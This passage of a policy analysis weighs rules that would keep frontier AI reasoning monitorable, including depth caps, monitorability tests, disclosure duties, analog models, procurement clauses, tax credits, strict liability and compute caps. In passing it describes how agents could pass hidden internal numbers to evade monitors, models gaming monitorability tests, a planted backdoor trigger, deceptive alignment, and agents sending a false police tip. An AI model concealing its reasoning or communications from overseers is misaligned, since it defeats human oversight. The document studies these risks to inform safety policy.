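Replacing loops with copied layers gets harder as the number of loops grows. The eight-layer design that makes 64 passes would need 260 stored layers, and 1,000 steps of Coconut-style reasoning with 22 layers would need 22,000. A ban would therefore work better against designs that loop many times than against the mild looping that OpenAI has reportedly adopted.

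A rule's wording also determines which architectures it bans. A rule that forbids a model from passing internal numbers from one word to the next would outlaw every transformer, since each token's list of numbers draws on the lists of earlier tokens. But a rule that only requires a written word between passes would allow the full-bandwidth transformer, which sends unreadable numbers back along with the word. The ban in the table avoids both problems by letting only text return to a layer the model has already used.

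Developers could stay under a cap on depth by making their models wider. Take the 44-layer model with lists of 2,048 numbers, whose depth is 3,212 steps, and suppose that is also the legal limit. Doubling the lists to 4,096 numbers adds only four steps per layer, because depth grows with the logarithm of width. Each layer now counts for 77 steps, so the developer has to drop three layers:

41 × 77 = 3,157.

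The new model has nearly four times as many weights and complies with the cap. It would probably be more capable and could do more within each step. OpenAI's larger models, which were both wider and deeper, were harder to monitor at equal capability.

A cap on depth would also miss some communication between models. Many companies now run large groups of AI agents, which could exchange stored internal numbers instead of written messages. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that some ways of doing this would hide what the agents tell each other while adding little to the measured depth. A cap would therefore need a separate rule for messages between agents.

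A shallow model is no safer if nobody reads its reasoning in time. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), OpenAI uses an AI monitor to review about 99.9 percent of its internal coding agents' work, but the review arrives about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, a risk score may appear only after the code has become part of the company's software. Both companies could comply with a rule about architecture and still discover an attack only after it had happened.

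### Testing for the result

A performance standard would avoid many of these tricks by testing whether monitors can catch misbehaviour. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a broad definition that would suit such a standard. It defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A developer could meet this standard with readable reasoning, tools that interpret the model's internal numbers, or both.

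The definition is hard to turn into a test. OpenAI's score multiplies the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that achieves 90 percent on both scores 0.81. So does one that catches 81 percent of misbehaviour and raises no false alarms, although it misses almost twice as much misbehaviour. A regulator would have to set a separate minimum for each share. It would also have to specify the monitor, because a stronger one can raise the score without any change to the model.

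The test conditions matter as well as the score. Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, so a developer could let its model reason at length during the tests and then sell it with a shorter setting. Testing every setting on sale would prevent this. It is harder to stop developers from training models to disclose misbehavior in situations like those in the tests, which would raise the score even if the models disclosed no more elsewhere. The Forum's brief advises against training chains of thought to "look nice", partly because monitoring fails once a model's written thoughts diverge from its actions.

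If a regulator set no fixed level and required only that each model be about as easy to monitor as the last, small losses could add up. If every new model were allowed to score 5 percent lower than its predecessor, the fifth could score 23 percent lower than the original. There is already evidence of such losses. In May, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with experts to describe how the properties that oversight depends on could weaken. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December AISI had tracked those properties in its tests of unreleased frontier models and found that many were weakening, some faster than it had expected.

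*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* considers a more flexible version, a gate that developers could pass with any method that keeps their models open to auditing. If a model failed because a new architecture had hidden its reasoning, the developer could undo that change. If chains of thought stopped being informative for every architecture, developers would have to find another way to inspect their models before they could continue. The rule would therefore still work if text stopped being a useful way to audit models. But undoing an architectural change after training could mean training the model again, so the gate would have to come early, before developers have spent much on a design that fails.

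A legally enforceable version of any of these tests is probably still some way off. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found no validated methods, agreed metrics or standard processes for monitoring AI systems in use. NIST was looking at deployed AI in general, and the tests designed specifically for chains of thought are better developed. But a leading set of those tests comes from OpenAI, one of the companies a regulator would want to examine.

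### Reporting without a limit

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed in September 2026 that companies report on their architectures without having to change them. The reports would cover the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, that would include roughly every model within 7 points of the frontier. Redwood Research wants prototypes included because outside researchers would otherwise learn about a new design only after companies had built products on it. Abandoning a design early is also cheaper for a company.

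Published depth figures are only upper limits, so a company could understate its model's depth by finding a clever way to calculate it. Redwood Research therefore suggests applying the same method to an open-weight model and reporting the ratio. For example, a company that calculates 20,000 steps for its own model and 10,000 for the open one would report a ratio of two, and the ratio would stay the same if a different method halved both figures.

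Outside evaluators would verify the company's reports, but they might not need to see the architecture. They could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. This protects trade secrets better than handing over the code, but it works only if employees know what the company has built and are willing to contradict it. Employees may also come forward late, as Lance Armstrong's teammates did, disclosing his doping only after he had won for years.

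Depth doesn't measure how much a model has learned to do without writing out its reasoning, so the proposal would also have companies test their models with no chain of thought, after extra training to bring out their full ability, and compare the results with the models' overall performance. Suppose a 4-point improvement in overall ability has usually come with a 2-point improvement on tasks done without written reasoning. If a new architecture raises both by 4 points, it has probably made hidden reasoning unusually easy. The comparison would also detect the same effect from a wider model or a training method, which a cap on depth would miss.

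About every six months, companies would also share evidence about monitorability, and outside experts would check it against the full results and run their own experiments. Each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would persuade it that one is safe, and how much capability it would give up for readable reasoning. Redwood Research adds that companies should disclose roughly how much of their research computing power and staff goes into such architectures. This would give early warning, because companies normally spend on a new design before they have a model that uses it.

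A company could still report a very deep model and release it. Disclosure changes designs only if somebody acts on the information. Appliance buyers could save money by reading an energy label, but AI customers gain much less from a shallow model. The pressure would therefore have to come mainly from governments, employees and large customers with something to lose from an accident.

Publishing the chains of thought themselves could do harm. The Forum's brief does not recommend it, because companies that expect the public to read a model's reasoning have a motive to make that reasoning look good. A better disclosure rule would require companies to give the text to inspectors in confidence.

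### Releasing a small copy

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that would let outsiders examine something closer to the product. Within three months of deploying a frontier model, a company would have to release a small analog with 0.5 to 5 percent as many weights, the same training data and an identical or closely matching type of architecture. If such a rule had applied to Astra, outsiders might have learned from the analog whether Astra loops its layers. However, the paper also promises that the analog would not reveal the frontier model's precise architecture, so a regulator would have to choose between a close match and secrecy.

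The case for analogs rests on experiments in which researchers transferred a safety fix from one model to another. In one experiment, they planted a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion weights and found an adjustment to its internal numbers that disabled the trigger. They then translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, where it cut the trigger's success rate from about 100 percent to under 5 percent. Other researchers transferred adjustments from models with 1 billion weights to one eight times as large. The proposed rule would need fixes to transfer to models 20 to 200 times as large.

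Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759. This looks too low if the company uses identical training data. Their budget includes 5,700 chip-hours for the initial training. That covers only about 420 billion tokens, even on H100 chips running at full speed, under the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Matching that would cost at least $2.5 million at the same hourly price, which is still affordable for a frontier developer.

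Analogs are less suited to measuring hidden reasoning. A small analog would probably need to write out more of its work than the frontier model, so its reasoning could be readable even if the frontier model's was not. The rule would be more useful for revealing what kind of architecture a company uses than for showing how safe the full-size model is.

### Readable reasoning as evidence

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argue on accountability grounds that greater capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI systems. They point to a series of incidents in 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. Investigators of such an incident need to know whether an agent misunderstood its instructions, made something up or deliberately deceived someone, because each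 would call for a different remedy.

Courts could judge an AI agent by asking whether its action would have been illegal if a person had done it. LawAI warns that this comparison becomes strained as agents do more things that no human can do, such as reasoning in internal numbers. A chain of thought at least gives a judge something like the notes or emails that lawyers use as evidence of a person's intent, although a model, like a person, can write down something other than its real reasons.

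A shallow architecture is not enough for this purpose, because someone also has to keep the text. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank that uses agents to check new customers' identities and credit histories. They argue that recording every reasoning step, tool and message between agents would be impractically expensive, and that several companies would each hold part of the record. A law could limit the burden by requiring full records only for agents that can do serious damage, or by letting companies delete the records after a few months if nothing has gone wrong.

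### What current law asks about architecture

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document the architecture, the number of parameters and the main design choices, with the reasons for those choices. Developers must give these documents to the European Commission's AI Office on request. If OpenAI offers Astra in the EU, the AI Office can therefore ask whether the model loops its layers, even if the public never finds out. The act also requires that humans can effectively oversee AI systems in high-risk uses, but it doesn't prescribe an architecture that would make this possible.

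The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including a high-level description of the architecture and how it differs from their other models. The code mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure, but it doesn't require readable reasoning.

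Architecture matters most in the code's treatment of "similarly safe or safer" models. A company can skip some work, including evaluation by independent outsiders, if a new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must not score noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference in architecture that could foreseeably increase the risk. A company that added loops to an existing model would have to consider whether the loops made the model harder to oversee, and if they did, the company could not skip this work.

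This provision is the closest thing to an architectural incentive in current law. It is sensible because it makes an unfamiliar design slightly more expensive without forbidding it. But it can do little at the frontier, because a new flagship model is nearly always more capable than its predecessor and so fails the benchmark condition whatever its architecture. The provision mostly affects smaller or cheaper versions, and the company itself first judges which differences matter.

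American state laws address design less directly. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. Help Net Security reports that developers must also file quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but that the companies' public documents name nobody responsible for them. The law allows any architecture, but a large loss of readability would be relevant to a developer's risk assessment, and the state could ask for more detail without creating a new kind of regulation. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

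SB 53 also shows that legislators can decide whom to regulate before they decide on a design. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a sufficiently large model. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for going further by regulating the whole company instead of individual models. This approach, called entity-based regulation, is well suited to regulating architecture in one respect, because a regulator could ask about every prototype and research project at the company, and the company couldn't escape regulation by changing how it builds a model.

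But an entity-based law still has to specify what the company must do. Requiring regulators to inspect OpenAI, for example, does not settle how many loops a model may use. The law would also miss a small company that invents a dangerous architecture until that company grew or a large one adopted the idea. Combined with Redwood Research's reports, it could cover the few developers able to train such a design at frontier scale, where hidden reasoning would do the most harm.

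### The risk of writing the rule too early

A standard can stay in force after the knowledge behind it is out of date. Suppose a government required readable chains of thought for ten years, and after three years researchers learned to read a model's internal numbers more reliably than its text. The rule would then protect the worse method of oversight. Developers and inspectors would have built their tools around the rule, and companies that had learned to comply would have a reason to defend it against newcomers. To avoid this problem, the Forum's brief limits its preference for written reasoning to the period before interpretability catches up. It also allows for the possibility that researchers may one day find it safer to train a model's reasoning steps directly, even if that makes the text less useful to monitors.

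Opponents of early standards have a good argument against a permanent design rule but a weaker one against a temporary rule. A cap that expired after 18 months would affect roughly one generation of frontier models, and going without loops would set a developer back by less than a month on the current estimate. Developers could easily recover from a mistake of that size, although the setback would grow if hidden reasoning became much more powerful while the cap was in force.

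Advocates of "radical optionality" want governments to prepare to act before they choose a rule. Governments would hire people who understand the models, give themselves the power to demand information, protect employees who report problems and pay for better tests. They could then regulate quickly and with better evidence if hidden reasoning turned out to be dangerous. They would also avoid locking the industry into the wrong design if the danger passed or took another form.

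Several proposals about monitoring take a similar approach. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo want governments to build the means of verification first. Korbak thinks most policies in this area have complicated trade-offs, but sees no significant downside to developing measures of monitorability and using them in decisions about training and deployment. The British government has also chosen to start with expertise. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers and hopes best practice will later inform formal standards.

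Expertise alone doesn't change what companies build. AISI found in December that models are getting harder to monitor, but developers can carry on regardless. The longer they do, the more research and software they will have built around the less readable designs. If a government waits for certainty, it may have no practical way to reverse the trend, even with excellent inspectors.

Compulsory reports would reduce this risk because they build a government's knowledge without committing it to a design. A legislature could also decide now what would trigger a temporary limit. For example, a company that reported more than twice the depth of its previous flagship might have to pass an independent monitoring test before training a larger version. The factor of two would be a political choice, like the number of inspections in 1963, and a company could still avoid the test by increasing depth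 in small steps unless the law also fixed a starting point. But companies would know the limit before they spent money on the next model, which was not the case with Astra.

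## Procurement, subsidies and liability

A government that can't settle on a legal limit for hidden reasoning can still make the safer design more profitable. It can buy only from developers who use that design, pay part of their costs, or make developers of riskier designs pay for more of the damage those designs cause. Developers still choose which design to use, so these incentives work only if enough money is at stake.

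Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue, and a safer design would cost it 5 percent of that in lost sales or extra computing. An incentive would have to be worth about $2.5 billion a year to persuade the developer to adopt it. If the design cost only 0.2 percent of revenue, $100 million a year would be enough.

### Buying on condition

A purchasing condition is a clause that an agency writes into its request for bids. Only companies that want the business have to accept it. An agency can usually add one without a vote in the legislature, so it is faster to adopt than a law but easier for the next administration to reverse.

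The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US federal government, put such a clause into effect on 19 October 2026. It applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that sellers must provide "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight. If a system reasons in steps, it must also offer a summary of the steps it records, but the seller need not explain the model's internal reasoning. A model that does more of its reasoning without writing it out therefore complies as easily as one that writes everything down, because it has fewer steps to summarise.

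In procurement, the buyer decides which models qualify. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may run its own tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. GSA could therefore probably add a test of monitorability. The clause already rewards openness slightly. Contractors have to pass its rules on foreign control down to some suppliers, but not for fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, code and data as well as the weights.

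The condition can also affect developers who never sell to the government directly. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that a contractor may have to meet the requirements even if another company controls the underlying model. The contractor then needs information and promises from that company.

Federal purchases would have to be very large to change the developer's choice in the example. If the government already spent $1 billion a year with the developer, it would have to pay three and a half times the normal price. Or, if half of each extra dollar of sales were profit, it could buy another $5 billion worth. The developer might also sell the safer model to the government and the riskier one to everyone else. Training two frontier models is expensive, but a developer with a suitably trained looped model might only need to run fewer loops for government customers.

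### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 shows how much pressure a government customer can apply and how it can misuse that pressure. The company had a contract worth up to $200 million and would not let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed to use it for any lawful purpose. In February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. His defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes as historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Hegseth also told military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic.

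The contract alone gave the government little leverage. Even if all $200 million came in one year, it would be only 0.4 percent of revenue for the developer with $50 billion in revenue. The order to contractors was a much stronger threat because it put Anthropic's sales to a whole industry at risk, but it was illegal. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026), the government conceded that no statute allowed it to bar contractors from all business with the company. Lin left the department free to choose its own suppliers.

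A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under another statute, voting 2–1 to let the department exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this statute as requiring only a reasonable concern that the product might be unreliable, not a hostile motive. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely.

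Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court's majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the contract allowed. By that reasoning, the Pentagon can count a design against a model if it limits what the model will do. A gatekeeper that blocks unproven actions would therefore be a commercial disadvantage. Making a model's reasoning readable carries less of this risk, because the model can still do everything the customer asks.

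GSA's first draft of its own clause, from March 2026, also worked against safety limits. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) reports that under this draft, an AI system "must not refuse" a request because of the seller's discretionary policies. GSA revised the clause twice before adopting it. Safety advocates who want the government to use its purchasing power have to expect that a later government will use it for something else.

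### Promising to buy what doesn't exist yet

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product at an agreed price once somebody has made it. It suits designs that aren't ready to sell, because developers know they will have a customer and the government pays nothing if they fail.

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, uses "catalytic regulation" to mean policies that reward safety without requiring it. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) cites Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government used its purchasing power to encourage the development of Covid-19 vaccines. Under Arbel's proposed "AI Safety Charter", companies that lead on safety would get priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. This is much looser than an advance market commitment, because Arbel doesn't name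 a quantity or price, or say who would judge which companies lead. A developer planning a training run therefore couldn't put a value on the reward.

A firm commitment would need a precise description of the product. For a vaccine, that can be a result in a clinical trial. For an interpretable model, it might be a score close to the best model's on agreed benchmarks, plus a test in which outsiders use the model's circuits to predict its mistakes. The government should also set a maximum running cost. Weight-sparse models cost at least 100 times as much to run as ordinary models of similar ability, so $1 billion spent on answers from weight-sparse models would buy no more than $10 million spent on answers from ordinary ones.

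Arbel would also let companies patent safety methods but require them to license the patents on fair terms. Rivals could use a method immediately, and its inventor would still earn something from it.

### Tax credits

In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel claim that AI companies spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety. They propose one tax credit for safety research and another for customers who buy safer products. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public AI safety work.

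In *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a more concrete research credit. A company would get back 25 percent of qualifying spending if it spent more than the year before and published its findings. The Treasury and the tax authority would decide what qualifies and could consult the standards agency NIST. The credit would expire after ten years.

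Suppose a company with $50 billion in revenue raises its safety spending from $500 million to $600 million. The proposed 25 percent credit could apply to the $100 million increase or to the full $600 million. The company would receive $25 million (0.05 percent of revenue) in the first case and $150 million (0.3 percent) in the second. It would have to raise spending again to qualify the next year.

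Even a much larger research credit wouldn't by itself persuade a developer to use a safer design, because the developer could collect the credit for studying one and still release the riskier model. Collecting $2.5 billion at 25 percent would also require $10 billion of qualifying research. The credit is more useful for reducing the safety tax. If $400 million of research cut the loss from 5 percent of revenue to 1 percent, the credit would cover $100 million of the research, and the incentive needed to change the developer's choice would fall from $2.5 billion to $500 million a year.

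Arbel's "AI Safety Usage Credit" would act directly on the choice of design. Customers of certified systems would get a tax credit, for example 10 percent of what they pay per token. In the example, the safer design brings in $47.5 billion. With a 5 percent credit, the developer could raise its prices until it received $50 billion, and its customers would still pay $47.5 billion after tax. If only 40 percent of sales went to customers who could claim the credit, the credit would have to be almost 12 percent, and higher still if customers kept part of the benefit. So 10 percent is roughly the right size, but it would cost the Treasury about $2.5 billion a year for this developer alone.

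The usage credit would also apply to foreign developers who sell in the United States. Arbel compares it to American tax advantages for energy-efficient products, which led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products.

The weakness of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal is certification. Narotzki, who reviewed an earlier draft, mentions standards from NIST or the international body ISO as a possible basis. Arbel wants certified systems to resist attacks and misuse, to have interpretable core reasoning, and to resist "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Nobody has a reliable test for deceptive alignment. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. If the first requirements were easy to meet, every developer would qualify and the government would spend billions without changing any design.

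### Orphan drugs and seat belts

The research credit is modelled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encourages companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. The Internal Revenue Code section *Clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases or conditions* sets the orphan drug credit at 25 percent of the cost of qualifying clinical tests, down from 50 percent before 2018. *Pharmaceutical Companies Reap Significant Tax Benefits*, a page by the consultancy Strike Tax, counts over 600 novel drugs since the act passed.

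Arbel argues that drug companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. AI developers have plenty of money too. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a safety team, but he says the team got only 1 or 2 percent.

The credit wasn't responsible for all 600 drugs. Companies would have developed some of them anyway, and the act also gives the maker of an orphan drug seven years of exclusive sales. Arbel's co-author, Eyal, may also have doubts, since she lists a work in progress called *Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall* (Eyal 2026).

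The drug credit is also much easier to administer than an AI version would be. A disease normally qualifies if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. Regulators designate the drug, and the credit covers only tests related to the designated disease. They later approve or reject the drug. AI safety research has no equivalent of the patient count or the final approval.

Arbel's other comparison is the three-point seat belt. Ford had offered belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from its safety campaign. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, let other manufacturers copy it, and built a valuable reputation for safety. Volvo did this without a subsidy, so the case shows the value of a reputation rather than of a tax credit. A seat belt also protects the people in the car, who have a reason to pay for it, whereas readable reasoning mostly protects people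 who aren't customers. Seat belts weren't required in all new American cars until a federal law nine years after Volvo's decision.

### Telling safety from capability

According to Arbel, the most serious objection to research subsidies is that safety spending is hard to distinguish from capability spending. More capable models tend to score better on many safety benchmarks, so a company can present ordinary progress as safety work. For example, OpenAI could have claimed a credit for the training behind InstructGPT, even though it had a commercial reason to do that work anyway.

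Arbel replies that companies already have every incentive to invest in capability, so diverting a modest safety subsidy would gain them little and could damage their reputation. But a company doesn't need to divert anything, because it can relabel its existing research as safety work. Doing this with $1 billion of research could earn it as much as $250 million. An auditor would struggle to prove the label wrong, since much of the research does serve both safety and capability. Narotzki adds that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge such claims. Compulsory publication would at least let outside researchers see what the public had paid for.

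A credit tied to a measured property of the design would be harder to abuse. For instance, inspectors could calculate a model's opaque serial depth, and only shallow models would qualify. Developers could still use the tricks that work against a legal cap, such as making each layer wider.

Arbel also proposes a presidential medal for safety research, partly because technical achievement is hard to fake. A medal wouldn't change a $2.5 billion decision, but it might affect where talented researchers want to work.

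### Strict liability

To win an ordinary negligence claim, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That is difficult when even the developer doesn't understand how its model works. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. Courts and legislatures already apply this standard to some very hazardous activities, such as transporting explosives.

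Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants to use strict liability to influence AI design. In *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes it for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any responsible company, which would then have to recover the others' shares. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Aguirre would combine these rules with hard caps on computing power.

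Developers could return to ordinary liability through several safe harbours. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* list systems that use little compute, perform below expert level, handle only a narrow set of tasks, or are passive, meaning they can't do much without direct human involvement. Systems that the developer can guarantee are safe and controllable also qualify. For every safe harbour except the compute limit, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, to a government agency or an auditor the agency has accredited.

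A company could therefore avoid strict liability by leaving out one of the three properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has expert ability but is also narrow. A company that sells a general assistant with expert-level skills would have to give up autonomy, and the assistant would have to stay passive "even under modest modification". That condition addresses predictors that a short program can turn into agents, but it would probably also prevent most capable language models from qualifying for the exemption, because developers can easily connect them to tools.

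For such a company, the only safe harbour that doesn't require a fixed loss of capability is a guarantee of safety, which nobody can yet give for a frontier model. Aguirre writes that good regulation changes the direction of innovation, not the amount. Yet he expects, and hopes, that under his rules companies would not build full AGI until they could make it trustworthy, so customers who wanted an autonomous general assistant would have to wait.

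The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make developers strictly liable if a frontier model caused a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year. The suggested threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. The bill exempts models built for a single task, but it has no safe harbour for passive or demonstrably controllable ones. Courts would decide liability after the event, so nobody would have to certify a design beforehand. In a summary of the bill, the institute argues that strict liability gives developers a strong incentive to make models safe before release.

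How strong depends on the damages and on how much the safer design reduces the risk. If D is what the developer would have to pay after a catastrophe, and the safer design lowers the yearly chance of one from q₁ to q₂, the design pays for itself when

(q₁ − q₂) × D > $2.5 billion.

The table assumes that the company is worth $500 billion, which is the most it could pay.

| Damage from a catastrophe | Reduction in yearly risk | Expected damage avoided per year | Developer's expected saving per year |
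|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 100 | $100 million | $100 million |
| $250 billion | 1 in 100 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $500 million |

In the last case, the safer design would prevent four times as much expected damage as it costs, but liability would give the developer only a fifth of the incentive it needs. That incentive also depends on what the developer believes. If its managers think the other design is just as safe, they won't expect the safer one to save them anything in liability. Aguirre concedes that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm, but he wants it because legislators could adopt it quickly while they work on detailed regulation.

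### Rewards or penalties

Subsidies reward safe developers, while liability penalises unsafe ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and penalties in a mathematical model of a technology race. Two developers compete for a large prize. A safe developer moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one moves at a higher speed s but has a probability p of losing its gains in a disaster. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

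Take s = 1.5. Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only if there is no disaster. They do better than the safe pair when

1.5 × (1 − p) > 1,

which means p is below 33 percent. Above about 78 percent, the danger is so great that developers choose safety without any incentive. In between, both would be better off safe, but an unsafe developer reaches the prize before a safe rival, so unsafe development spreads.

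In this middle range, penalties that slow unsafe developers usually work better than rewards that speed up safe ones. The exception is a reward that slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient much more. Below 33 percent, very effective penalties can suppress fast development that is beneficial in the model, while rewards do no harm. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and suggest that penalties may work better when it is clearly high.

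The model only loosely matches government policy. In it, developers reward and punish each other, for example by sharing staff or reporting misconduct, and these incentives change how fast they develop AI, not how much they earn. The faster clearances in Arbel's charter are closer to such a reward than a tax credit is.

A more serious limitation is that a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk. Suppose it also cost outsiders ten times the value of the prize. Because unsafe races finish 1.5 times as fast, those losses would also come 1.5 times as often, and fast development would be worthwhile only if

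1.5 × (1 − p) − 1.5 × 10p > 1.

That requires p to be below about 3 percent. The range in which penalties can do harm is then less than a tenth as large, so the argument for rewards under uncertainty is much weaker for the catastrophic risks that safer architectures are meant to prevent.

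## Compute rules

Tax credits and safe harbours work only if someone can judge how safe a design is. Enforcing a compute rule only requires inspectors to count operations or chips, but the rule applies to a system's scale, not its design. When compute is scarce, developers look for designs that get more out of each operation, and some of those designs are harder to monitor. Recurrent depth is the test case, because OpenAI reportedly used it in GPT-6 Astra to get more performance from a smaller model.

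### Four kinds of rule

A reporting threshold gives a developer extra duties once a model's training compute passes a set amount. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, so its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and includes compute used for later fine-tuning. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a federal bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold that would also make developers hand over their code, weights and detailed architecture on request. Deploying a model without complying would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

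Compute thresholds have little effect on frontier research because a developer far above the threshold gains nothing by saving a few operations. Smaller developers have a reason to stay just below the threshold, and efficient methods help them do it.

Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes capping the computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which any model runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The second limit is about the speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at full capacity. Developers would have to report their totals once they reached 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A cap encourages efficiency much more strongly than a threshold does, because a developer at the limit can't improve its models by making them bigger.

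Governments could also tax, subsidise or ration compute. Expensive compute should encourage research on using less of it, as expensive fuel encouraged research on cleaner cars. Developers have less reason to try complicated designs when compute is cheap.

Limits on chip sales encourage research on ways to compensate for whatever the permitted chips lack. Looping becomes more attractive if those chips lack memory, because a looped model stores fewer weights, but it helps less if they lack speed.

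### What a developer would do at the cap

Suppose a developer's latest model used all 10²⁷ FLOP that Aguirre's limit allows. If the developer's compute had kept growing fivefold a year, its model a year later would have used 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the limit, the developer has to make up for the missing factor of five in some other way or improve its models more slowly.

Every pass through a looped model counts toward the compute cap, so looping doesn't get around it. But on the SMELT study's figures, a looped model at the cap would perform like an ordinary model trained with 1.07 to 1.22 times as much compute. Because such gains multiply, they should be compared on a logarithmic scale, where looping covers only 4 to 12 percent of the missing factor of five.

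Giving up looping would normally put a developer 9 to 27 days behind. Under the cap, with compute frozen and software efficiency still tripling each year, the delay is 23 to 66 days. The cap makes any given compute saving worth about two and a half times as much time, regardless of its effect on readability.

The developer would try other methods too, and several of them are harmless to monitoring.

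| Next step | Effect on compute | Likely effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Use better training text | Fewer operations for the same result | None from the architecture |
| Use only some of the weights for each token | Fewer operations per token | Little change in depth |
| Loop half the layers twice | 6.8 to 18 percent less for training | More hidden steps per stored layer |
| Train a smaller model that reasons at greater length | Less for training, more for each use | Usually easier to monitor |
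| Replace written reasoning with Coconut-style reasoning | Saves only if a hidden step achieves more than a written one | Much less to read |

The smaller model that reasons at length, which did well in OpenAI's monitorability tests, is the most encouraging of these. A cap on training compute alone would give developers a reason to choose it. A tight cap on running compute would discourage it, because written reasoning takes many operations. Aguirre's limit on running compute is loose enough to allow long reasoning. A model that uses a trillion weights per token needs about 2 × 10¹² operations for each token, so under that limit it could write 50 million tokens a second, or 50,000 a second for each of 1,000 agents.

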